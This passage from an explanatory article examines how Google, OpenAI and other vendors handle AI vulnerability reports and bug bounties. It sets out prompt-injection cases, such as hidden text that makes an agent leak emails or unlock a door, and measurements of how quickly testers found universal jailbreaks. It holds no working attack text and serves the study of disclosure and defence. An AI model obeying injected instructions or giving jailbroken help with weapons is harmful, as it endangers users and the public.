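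This is good advice for users, but few seem to think of a model that way. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be loading one in Keras. Their average rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small, but the result supports treating the failure as a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition, which covers violations of implicit policies. A setting called safe mode that is on by default gives users reason to expect protection.

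The Keras team accepted the report that Google's security team had declined. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the public advisory, records that staff of Google's open-source reward programme had advised the finder to contact the Keras team directly. The team extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3. Google, which had declined to fix the flaw as a security matter, was the CNA that assigned it CVE-2025-9905.

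### Where Huntr's rules stop

All these reports concern code or files. Under the open-source guidelines, Huntr would typically reject anything that was not a fault in code, anything affecting a live website, and any demonstration on a copy of the software that someone else hosted. If a customer had got a supermarket's recipe assistant to give a martini recipe, Huntr would have rejected the report for all three reasons. The model file programme wouldn't accept it either, because nothing is wrong with how the model is stored. The customer would need a programme that buys reports on model behaviour, such as Mozilla's 0din.

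Huntr now pays people to make models misbehave, but only in competitions. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* announced the first for 12 June 2026. Contestants try to make an AI agent, such as a mock stockbroker's assistant, take an action that its instructions forbid, and their leaderboard rank determines their prize. Software detects successes, so nobody has to write or triage a report. Huntr can do this because it built the agent and decided beforehand which actions count as violations. A vendor often has to decide what counts as a violation after it receives a complaint about its chatbot.

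## Which reports Google, OpenAI and other vendors accept

Google and OpenAI try to define violations in advance by publishing rules on which AI failures they will pay for. Both pay for reports of attacks that harm other users, but generally not for reports of ways to get a chatbot to write something it shouldn't. They pay different amounts for similar attacks. Most other AI vendors don't mention AI failures in their rules.

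### Google's criteria of 2023

Google published its first criteria for AI reports on 26 October 2023, three months after it and other companies made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. Google (2023) wrote that it wanted outsiders to find and report problems specific to its AI systems. It added the criteria to its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), which pays for reports of product features that people can misuse.

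Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the example of a social app that looks up a user's phone contacts to see which friends have joined. If the app doesn't limit the number of lookups, a spammer can use it to build a large database of users. Google would keep a feature like this and add protection against large-scale misuse. So before it accepted AI reports, Google was already paying for reports of problems it would mitigate rather than fix.

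Google paid for most kinds of AI attack only under certain conditions. A researcher who recovered text from a model's training data could earn a reward only if the text was sensitive and non-public. Stealing a model counted only if the researcher extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential one. Tricking a model into misclassifying something counted if it defeated a security control, but not if nobody could use the mistake to cause harm. A backdoor in a model counted only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

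Google rejected jailbreaks, hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) and factual errors that a user produced in their own session. It also rejected harmful answers if the information was already available online, which fits CERT/CC's idea that a vulnerability lets an attacker do something they otherwise couldn't. These criteria mostly follow the outcome view, since the same technique could earn a reward or nothing depending on who was harmed and what they lost.

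Google's rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, based on an attack's impact and probability. The probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim was likely to notice. A report that scored low on both impact and probability earned only public credit.

### The AI Vulnerability Reward Program

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a separate programme, the AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Researchers had by then earned more than $430,000 for AI reports. But according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google security managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett said that the scope of the rewards "wasn't always clear".

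Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that Google's new AI programme covers issues in which interaction with a large language model or another generative system is integral to the problem. The Keras flaw would not qualify as an AI issue under that definition, because the attack succeeds before the model answers anything. Google has other bounties for ordinary software, but it has narrowed the one for open-source software. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that this programme stopped taking product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026, after receiving many invalid automated reports.

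Google sorts its AI products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. The third tier, called "other", contains most other AI features in Google products.

Google's program has eight categories of attack, two for security and six for abuse. The table gives the highest base rewards, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* and Particle.news's *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

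| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 (flagship), $15,000 (standard) |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Obtains a victim's sensitive information without their approval | $15,000 (flagship and standard), $10,000 (other) |
| Phishing enablement | Plants convincing fake content on a Google site, where other users will see it | $5,000 |
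| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment with little action by the victim | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Obtains data from resources that should be out of reach | Smaller amounts |
| Unauthorised product use | Turns on features on Google's servers without permission | Smaller amounts |
| Denial of service | Persistently stops the service from working | Smaller amounts |

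Bonuses for a well-written report and for novelty can raise the top reward from $20,000 to $30,000. One panel now judges every report and pays the highest amount possible under the security or abuse categories, so a researcher doesn't lose money by choosing the wrong category.

Google pays much more for reports of attacks that harm users than for reports of attacks that harm Google itself. Reporting an attack that alters a user's account can earn four times as much as reporting one that steals a model's parameters, even though Google's 2023 criteria described its models as sensitive intellectual property and their protection as a high priority.

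### Whether Google pays for prompt injection

Press reports disagree on whether Google's new programme covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both list them as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and "alignment issues", meaning cases where a model doesn't behave as its developer intended. TechRadar lists prompt injections among the vulnerabilities that Google covers.

Prompt injection causes confusion because it is a technique, while Google's categories describe results. Google excludes content-related issues, so it won't pay for an injection that only makes the model write text it shouldn't. An injection that changes a victim's account or leaks their data belongs in one of the two highest-paying categories. Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $* gives the examples of an indirect injection that makes Google's home assistant unlock a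 door and an attack that summarises a user's emails and sends them to the attacker.

Google's 2023 criteria explicitly covered prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. They also covered injections into tools whose answers influence decisions that directly affect users. The second category seems to cover a hidden line in a job application that makes a screening tool favour the applicant.

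Suppose Google ran the supermarket's recipe assistant. It would not reward a customer for talking the assistant into giving a martini recipe, or for telling it to forget about cooking and write limericks. A researcher who showed that a stranger's web page could make the assistant add twelve lemons to a customer's basket would have a case for a reward, because the attack changes something in the victim's account. But Google requires a "clear security impact", and adding lemons to a basket may not qualify.

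Google's criteria roughly, but not exactly, reward indirect injection and exclude direct injection. Under the 2023 criteria, a user could earn a reward by typing instructions that got a model to reveal its initial prompt (the developer's standing instructions), if the prompt contained sensitive information. An indirect injection that only turned one summary of a web page into a limerick would probably earn nothing.

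Planted text that makes an assistant tell a user the wrong dose of a medicine is hard to classify. It is a vulnerability under the outcome view, but it isn't a rogue action as Google defines one, because it doesn't change the user's account or data. It counts as context manipulation only if the effect on the assistant lasts. Google's panel would have to decide whether it was an attack on a user or just bad content.

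### Publication of Google's reports

Google requires researchers to give it time to fix a problem before they publish, but it doesn't pay them to keep the problem secret. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Huntr's model file programme, by contrast, forbids researchers from telling any third party about the problems they find.

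Under the policy in *Expanding Transparency*, Google will also automatically publish reports that researchers submit from 1 December 2026 onwards and that earn at least $10,000 in its main bounty, the Google & Alphabet VRP. It will wait at least 30 days after fixing the flaw. The announcement does not mention the AI programme. If Google applied the same threshold there, only rogue actions and data exfiltration could reach it, since the full bonus would raise a $5,000 reward only to $7,500. Researchers would then learn little from the published reports about which reports Google accepts in its lower-paying categories.

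### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and excluded model safety issues from the start. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's reason, that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This reasoning has shaped all of OpenAI's later rules.

OpenAI would not pay for jailbreaks, getting a model to "say bad things", or getting it to write malicious code, under its rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd when the top reward was still $20,000. It put this exclusion between two lines of capital letters telling readers to stop and not skim. The one exception was a problem with prompts or responses that also had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service the bounty covered.

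Some of the other exclusions help researchers avoid mistaking ordinary chatbot behavior for a break-in. A chatbot can pretend to be a computer and print convincing results for commands it never ran, so a researcher may wrongly believe they have broken into a server. ChatGPT can also run real code, but this is an intended feature, and the code runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of OpenAI's systems. A report of a suspected escape from the sandbox must include technical details of the machine that ran the code.

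### The Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty. According to OpenAI (2026), it accepts issues that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. That makes it close to a bounty for "flaws" in the broader sense, but its three categories are fairly narrow.

**Agentic risks** concern products that act on a user's behalf, such as an AI browser. The main example is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This category also covers agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and other harmful actions if the researcher can show the harm is plausible and material. Researchers can test risks from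 the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools, if they follow the tool operators' terms.

OpenAI's "proprietary information" category covers model outputs that reveal company secrets about how its models reason, and other flaws that expose confidential information.

**Account and platform integrity** covers ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust, or evade a ban. A flaw that gives users access to features or data beyond their permissions should be reported to the security bounty instead.

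Much of this has little to do with a model's output. Someone may not need to send the model a message to evade an account ban, and website operators dealt with ban evasion long before chatbots existed.

OpenAI now accepts safety reports, but only if they overcome its old objection to them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a report must identify a problem in the design or implementation of a current product that a clear set of steps can address. OpenAI said it wanted to reward bug fixes and could not reward "requests for general product improvements". It may also pay for harmful flaws outside the three categories, case by case, if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report that a model flatters people too readily would presumably be rejected under this rule, even if the flattery did great harm.

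Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI cites mild examples, such as a model using rude language or giving information that anyone could find with a search engine. For more serious content, it runs separate programmes with restricted entry, including one that pays for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards. The top reward in that programme is $50,000, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*.

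### What similar attacks earn at the two companies

OpenAI and Google both pay for reports of prompt injection that harms a victim, but they classify it differently. Google treats an injection that steals a user's emails as a security matter and offers up to $15,000 before bonuses. OpenAI lists the same kind of attack under safety, where the maximum reward is $7,500, according to Quinn's report on the launch for the news site Digit. OpenAI's safety and security teams can move reports between the two programmes, so a researcher with a serious case might still receive a security reward, though the published rules don't guarantee it.

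The classification now matters more, because OpenAI has raised its security rewards. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported that the company raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. That sum was for exceptional discoveries, and most rewards were far smaller. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* mentions researchers at Parameter Labs who received $5,000 for a vulnerability that let them read private chats.

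On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced higher rewards for ordinary findings too. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000. The base reward for an exceptional one is still at most $100,000, but bonuses can raise the total to about $172,000.

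That total is the base multiplied by 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature, 1.15 for a high-quality report and, judging by the arithmetic, another 1.15 for a researcher's record with the programme. The same multipliers explain an example in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, where the reward for a way to take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. OpenAI presented both totals as illustrations, not as payments it had made.

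The increase applied to the security bounty. If the Safety Bug Bounty still pays no more than $7,500, a researcher who takes over an account through a faulty web page can now earn several times as much as one who takes over a victim's AI agent with hidden text. On the outcome view, this difference is hard to justify when the victim loses the same thing in both cases.

### Where the unpaid reports go

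Google asks people to report jailbreaks and other content problems through the feedback functions in its products. According to SecurityWeek, these reports should include the model used and the context of the conversation. Génération-NT reports that Google considers one-off rewards unsuitable for content problems because they need long-term work across several disciplines.

OpenAI has a model behaviour feedback form for issues outside its security bounty. It doesn't pay for these reports, but says its researchers use them to improve the model. Its "safe harbor", a promise of protection for research done in good faith, covers people who study model issues under its rules. In a few cases, OpenAI may reward academic papers on model safety or on the disclosure of weights and training data. Researchers send these papers to a separate email address.

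These channels let a company collect many examples of the same weakness, which may be more useful for retraining a model than a single polished report. They are less suited to coordinated disclosure, because a researcher who wants to publish needs to agree on a date with the company, and a feedback button offers no obvious way to do that.

### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Google and OpenAI are unusual in having detailed rules. To study the rest of the industry, Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a technology research firm, and searched for their disclosure policies on bounty platforms, company websites and elsewhere. The second version of their paper, whose figures differ from those in the first, covers 168 documents, one for each company with any way to receive reports. The researchers found no way to report flaws to the other 96 companies (36%).

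About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a disclosure policy without payment. Another 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact. Companies that provide AI models were much less likely than the rest to lack any reporting channel, at 8%. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% lacked one. Piao and colleagues suggest this may be because outsiders find those products harder to reach and attack.

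Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI issues in their policies. Piao and colleagues collected 140 mentions of specific AI failures from these policies and recorded whether each was in or out of scope.

| Type of failure | Mentions in scope | All mentions | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
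| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection is 10 of 14 mentions, not 71% of vendors, and those mentions come from at most ten of the 264 companies. With so few mentions, one changed policy could shift a percentage by several points. The paper also gives conflicting figures for hallucination (17% in the introduction, 14% in the results) and harmful output (45% and 42%). The counts in its table support 14% and 45%.

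The order is more informative than the exact figures. Vendors nearly always accept failures they describe by the security property violated, such as access to another customer's data, but less often accept those they describe by what the model produced. Their reasons for rejecting AI reports include a lack of measurable impact (eight vendors) and the view that the model was behaving as expected (seven).

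Payment also varies. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that accepted reports about AI and published their prices. Twenty paid the same for these reports as for other vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None offered more for an AI report than its maximum for an ordinary vulnerability.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 companies into three profiles. They call 46 **proactive** because they acknowledge AI failures and explain, at least roughly, what to do about them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and give researchers definitions, examples or testing guides. Skyscanner, a travel search company, supplies a sample query for testing its AI for bias. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, add AI products or types of attack to their existing rules with little explanation. The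 remaining eight exclude AI issues from their bounties but offer another channel for reporting them. OpenAI was one of these eight when the study's data ended in August 2025, before the company opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

The largest group, with 115 companies, is **silent**. These vendors accept vulnerability reports but haven't updated their rules for AI. They may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI failures in its policy, but it has fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Another 49 of the silent vendors use platforms such as HackerOne, where a researcher can choose an AI category when submitting a report but can't tell whether the vendor will accept it.

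The other 103 companies are **restrictive**, though only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor has refused them since December 2018, and its exclusion is the earliest mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found in any policy. The Brazilian bank Nubank describes its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 companies have no channel for reporting flaws of any kind, whether in AI or in other systems such as web servers.

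The paper's headline figure is 48 companies that mention AI, but its profiles add up to 53, with 46 proactive companies and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, though it has little effect on the overall picture.

### Policies compared with reported incidents

Piao and colleagues compared these rules with incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on media reports. They matched 320 of the 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 to 47 of the vendors. Content harms such as discrimination and misinformation made up 41% of the matched incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about them.

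The technical problems that vendors prefer to hear about, such as attacks on AI systems and a lack of robustness, made up 29% of incidents in the database, and privacy failures made up another 11%. Model theft and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, feature prominently in large vendors' rules but hardly appear in the database. Each belongs to a category with less than 10% of incidents.

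Vendors have also been slow to add some attacks to their rules. Researchers published the first academic attack for extracting a model in 2016, but no company in the sample said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors responded faster to attacks on chatbots, and many did so within a year or two of ChatGPT's release.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the survey of policies. Because the database over-represents newsworthy events, it probably exaggerates the share of content harms. A late policy change doesn't prove neglect, because the vendor may already have accepted AI reports under its general rules or found the problems through its own testing. Piao and colleagues could not see the scope of ten private bounties, and companies outside Gartner's lists may behave differently.

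Piao and colleagues also studied vendors' stated policies, not how vendors apply them. A company with generous rules may reject most of the AI reports it receives, and one whose rules don't mention them may pay for them. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track content harms through dedicated reporting channels and share enough data for outsiders to study them, but they don't conclude that bounties should cover these harms.

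## Arguments over paying for jailbreaks

Vendors give five main reasons, of varying strength, for refusing to pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Google have explained them most fully. Several of the reasons concern whether a jailbreak is serious rather than whether a bounty is a good way to collect jailbreaks.

### Defects that a vendor can fix

OpenAI has argued since it opened its security bounty in 2023 that bounties are for discrete defects the vendor can fix directly. It says jailbreaks don't qualify because dealing with them "often involves substantial research and a broader approach".

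Bug bounties need not be limited to flaws that can be patched, because security teams already manage problems that have no fix. Google's abuse programme pays for reports of ways to misuse features that Google intends to keep, and the CVE catalogue has an entry for the weakness in MD5, which no patch can remove. Piao and colleagues found only two vendors that excluded AI failures because they couldn't patch them. Five objected that such failures were hard to reproduce, and four considered the risk low.

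The premise about jailbreaks is more accurate for the model than for the system around it. Nobody can trace a jailbreak to one faulty line in a model's weights. But many safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a vendor can update those without retraining the model. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.6*, a safety document on the models of that name, that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. Software vendors handle ordinary bug reports in much the same way.

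Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) go further in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers.

OpenAI could reply that blocking a class of jailbreaks is only a mitigation, since the model itself is as easy to jailbreak as before. This reply is strong for open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies that people have downloaded, and users can switch off the filters. For a model running on the vendor's own computers, the reply shows only that the repair is incomplete. OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty asks for "discrete remediation steps" instead of a direct fix. A change to a filter could meet that test, but the programme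 still excludes jailbreaks.

### An endless supply

In late 2024, Google reviewed its first year of AI bounties and explained why it had excluded jailbreaks. It wrote that there may be "an infinite number of possible jailbreaks for any particular model" and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. If so, a vendor could pay for jailbreaks indefinitely without reducing the number that remain.

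Google also had difficulty with duplicates. Its bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, but with jailbreaks its staff often can't tell whether two reports describe the same one. If they treat every new wording as a new flaw, Google pays repeatedly for one weakness, but if they are too quick to call reports duplicates, researchers get nothing for original work.

But an infinite number of wordings can exploit a limited number of weaknesses. Countless different login lines would have triggered the Apache memory fault, all through the same uncleared slot. FAR.AI's work suggests that jailbreaks also share basic techniques. Its researchers identified these techniques in known jailbreaks, and a program then recombined them into a vast range of attacks. A vendor could pay for a new technique but not for each new combination.

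Google's difficulty remains because, unlike Apache's programmers, a model's developers usually can't identify the shared cause. They have to group jailbreaks by appearance or by which defence stops them, and researchers will dispute some of the groupings. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to find objective ways to judge their impact and identify duplicates. It still excluded jailbreaks when it opened its separate AI programme a year later.

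The argument also leaves out the effort of finding a jailbreak. Even if the supply is infinite, a vendor benefits when each report makes the next jailbreak harder to find.

### How hard safeguards are to break

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by trying to get past them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Using one worked about as well as asking a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

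Jailbreaks had become harder to find, at least in some cases. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

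This comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In an AISI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker said that a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across providers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort and money that companies put into them.

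In 2026 AISI's testers spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. AISI had earlier needed only 10 minutes for requests outside biology. The increase may mean that strong protection has spread to hacking, but the tests are hard to compare because they used different models. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

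FAR.AI measured cost instead of time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as chemical weapons or hacking, and estimated how much an attacker using their program would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

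| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | $58 for all subjects, $24 for hacking alone |

The $14,000 figure applies only to this method of searching. FAR.AI held some attacks back and says a skilled attacker could probably find many more. According to Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. AISI's testers had extensive inside access that ordinary attackers lack.

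These results support part of OpenAI's argument. Nobody has fixed jailbreaks in the sense that Apache fixed its memory fault, and AISI was still breaking the best-defended systems in 2026. But vendors can make jailbreaks much harder to find. AISI's reasons for the progress it saw include faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks, as well as better training and monitoring, so its figures don't show how much outside reports contributed.

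Google's argument about supply is strongest for weakly defended models. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in the two weaker models, and it says known defences exist against every weakness it found. Paying for those jailbreaks one at a time would waste money that the vendor could spend on installing the defences. The argument is much weaker for a model that takes an expert hours to break, because the vendor then learns from a report about a jailbreak that an attacker would struggle to find. A jailbreak bounty therefore makes most sense for a vendor that has already built strong safeguards.

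The two models that did better in FAR.AI's test come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both pay for some jailbreaks through restricted programmes. Google and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. Four models are too few to show that bounties caused the better results, and a company that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to pay outsiders to test them.

### Harm outside the user's own session

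Google also said in its 2024 review that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session. The argument is that a bounty is supposed to protect people from attackers, but in these cases the attacker is the only person affected. Google cautiously said that this makes the effect on users hard to assess, and acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm.

The argument works for a user who gets a chatbot to insult him, but not for one who uses its answer against somebody else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

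Google's abuse programme already covers some harm to people outside the attacker's own session, such as when spammers harvest contact details without entering anyone else's account. In that case, Google can see whose details the spammer collected. A jailbreak can also harm other people, but its severity is harder to judge because the vendor sees only some text and the harm depends on what the user does next.

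The US government has also treated a jailbreak as a risk to the public rather than to the person who typed it. According to Forkast, it disabled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of jailbreak vulnerabilities and lifted the controls on 1 July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the cause as an alleged jailbreak limited to hacking.

### Information that is available elsewhere

OpenAI and Google have refused to pay for answers that anyone could easily find online. They apply the sensible principle that a jailbreak matters only if it gives an attacker something they couldn't otherwise get, and many jailbreaks produce nothing new. For example, a customer who talks a supermarket's assistant into giving a martini recipe could have found one in seconds.

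Whether a jailbreak adds anything depends on the model and the request, and models have become more useful than a search engine for some dangerous work. AISI asked people without expertise to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. A model can also adapt instructions to what the reader already knows and help when an experiment goes wrong, which is help that isn't public even though the individual facts may all be.

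This evidence doesn't mean that every jailbreak on a dangerous subject is serious. An attacker who gets a feasible protocol still has to carry it out. AISI also warns that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow. A researcher who submits a page of alarming text has shown that the safeguard failed, but not that the text would help an attacker.

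The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much they help attackers instead of excluding jailbreaks as a class. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's draft rating system for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The most important score is how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero, because criminals already sell that service. It scores higher if the model helps the attacker do it better than those services can.

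This is a better use of the principle than a blanket exclusion, but the alternatives used for comparison include other AI models with weaker safeguards. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, a jailbreak of a well-defended model adds less, so the jailbreak may get a lower rating even though the vendor's safeguard has failed just as badly. The Forum says that a zero rating doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and it advises people not to rely on the draft while it collects comments.

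### Feedback buttons instead of bounties

Google's other reason for excluding content problems, given in 2025, is that they need long-term work on many reports, while a bounty rewards a single finding. Google adds in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that feedback tools inside its products record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that its safety teams need to work out why a model misbehaved and to retrain it.

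Google's experience with bounty reports gives this some support. Its staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video, because closely related models can respond differently and later training can make a problem disappear and return. A feedback button records which version of the model was in use when the problem occurred.

The argument is much less convincing for a universal jailbreak. One report can reveal a method that gets past a safeguard for many kinds of requests, so the vendor doesn't need many complaints before it acts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found they could flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. The thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. A separate form for legal complaints carried a warning that submitting it didn't guarantee any action.

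SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model problems from its bug bounty and directs them to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore such reports because a written record could help someone sue them, but they offer no direct evidence that this was SpaceXAI's reason.

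Researchers who get no answer may publish instead. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to report flaws. They link this difficulty to the many jailbreaks that people post on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave repeat a warning from Anthropic that researchers might sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate outlet that pays well.

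The black market is a reason to pay for jailbreaks, but the other complaints are mostly about being ignored. A vendor could address those complaints with an unpaid reporting channel whose staff reply, accept a description of the method and agree on a publication date. Paying without doing these things may not help much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X because the existing bounties would require them to keep their findings secret indefinitely.

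### Vulnerable, reportable or worth paying for

The dispute mixes three separate questions: whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, whether people should be able to report it, and whether the vendor should pay for the report.

Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability depends on which policy it violates and what it lets an attacker do. The arguments about the user's own session and about information available elsewhere are relevant because they concern who could be harmed and how much the attacker gains. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks isn't relevant, because CERT/CC's definition doesn't require a vulnerability to have a fix or limit how many vulnerabilities a product can have.

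Google and OpenAI already ask for reports of the content problems they won't pay for, and a vendor can accept a report without agreeing that it describes a vulnerability. Critics of both companies want reporting channels that work better. In September 2025, according to Professional Security, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI suggested principles for programmes that pay for ways around safeguards and for programmes that only take reports. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, advises organisations to decide explicitly how they will take in AI findings before the volume of reports forces them to.

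Whether a vendor should pay for jailbreaks depends on whether money will bring in reports that it can use and wouldn't otherwise get. OpenAI's argument about fixes and Google's about supply and feedback both bear on this. They are good reasons not to pay for every rude answer or new wording of a known trick, but poor reasons to refuse payment for a new universal jailbreak that gets a well-defended model to give real help with a weapon.

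A jailbreak can be worth reporting even if it doesn't earn a payment. If two researchers find the same serious jailbreak, the second has still found a vulnerability and should report it, but a bounty that rewards only the first reporter will pay them nothing. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

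## Programmes that pay for jailbreaks and other model failures

A few programmes pay for failures in a model's behaviour. Their organisers have to decide in advance which failures to pay for, because a model can produce far more bad answers than anyone could afford to reward. Mozilla's 0din sets prices for several types of failure in other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay much larger sums for one precisely defined failure in their own models.

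### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2021 Twitter ran an early contest to find harms other than security flaws in its photo-cropping software. The software cropped photos for previews by predicting where people would look, and users had complained that it favoured white faces. Twitter published the code, offered a top prize of $3,500 for demonstrations of harm and announced the winners at the DEF CON hacking conference. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won by generating altered versions of the same faces and showing that the software tended to favour those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

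One badly cropped photo would have been weak evidence of bias, as one rejected applicant would be for a hiring model. A contest suited the search for bias because judges could compare whole investigations, and Twitter knew the cost beforehand. But it lasted only about a week, and bias can appear in any later version of a model.

### What 0din buys

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched the bug bounty programme 0din (short for 0Day Investigative Network) in 2024. Mozilla complained in *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* that some AI developers' bounties covered the supporting software but not the models, and that other developers' model bounties were temporary and helped only their own products.

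Mozilla's programme had two precedents, which iDefense opened in 2002 and TippingPoint in 2005. Both bought reports of flaws in almost any vendor's software. TippingPoint sold equipment that blocks network attacks, so it could protect its own customers while the vendor worked on a patch.

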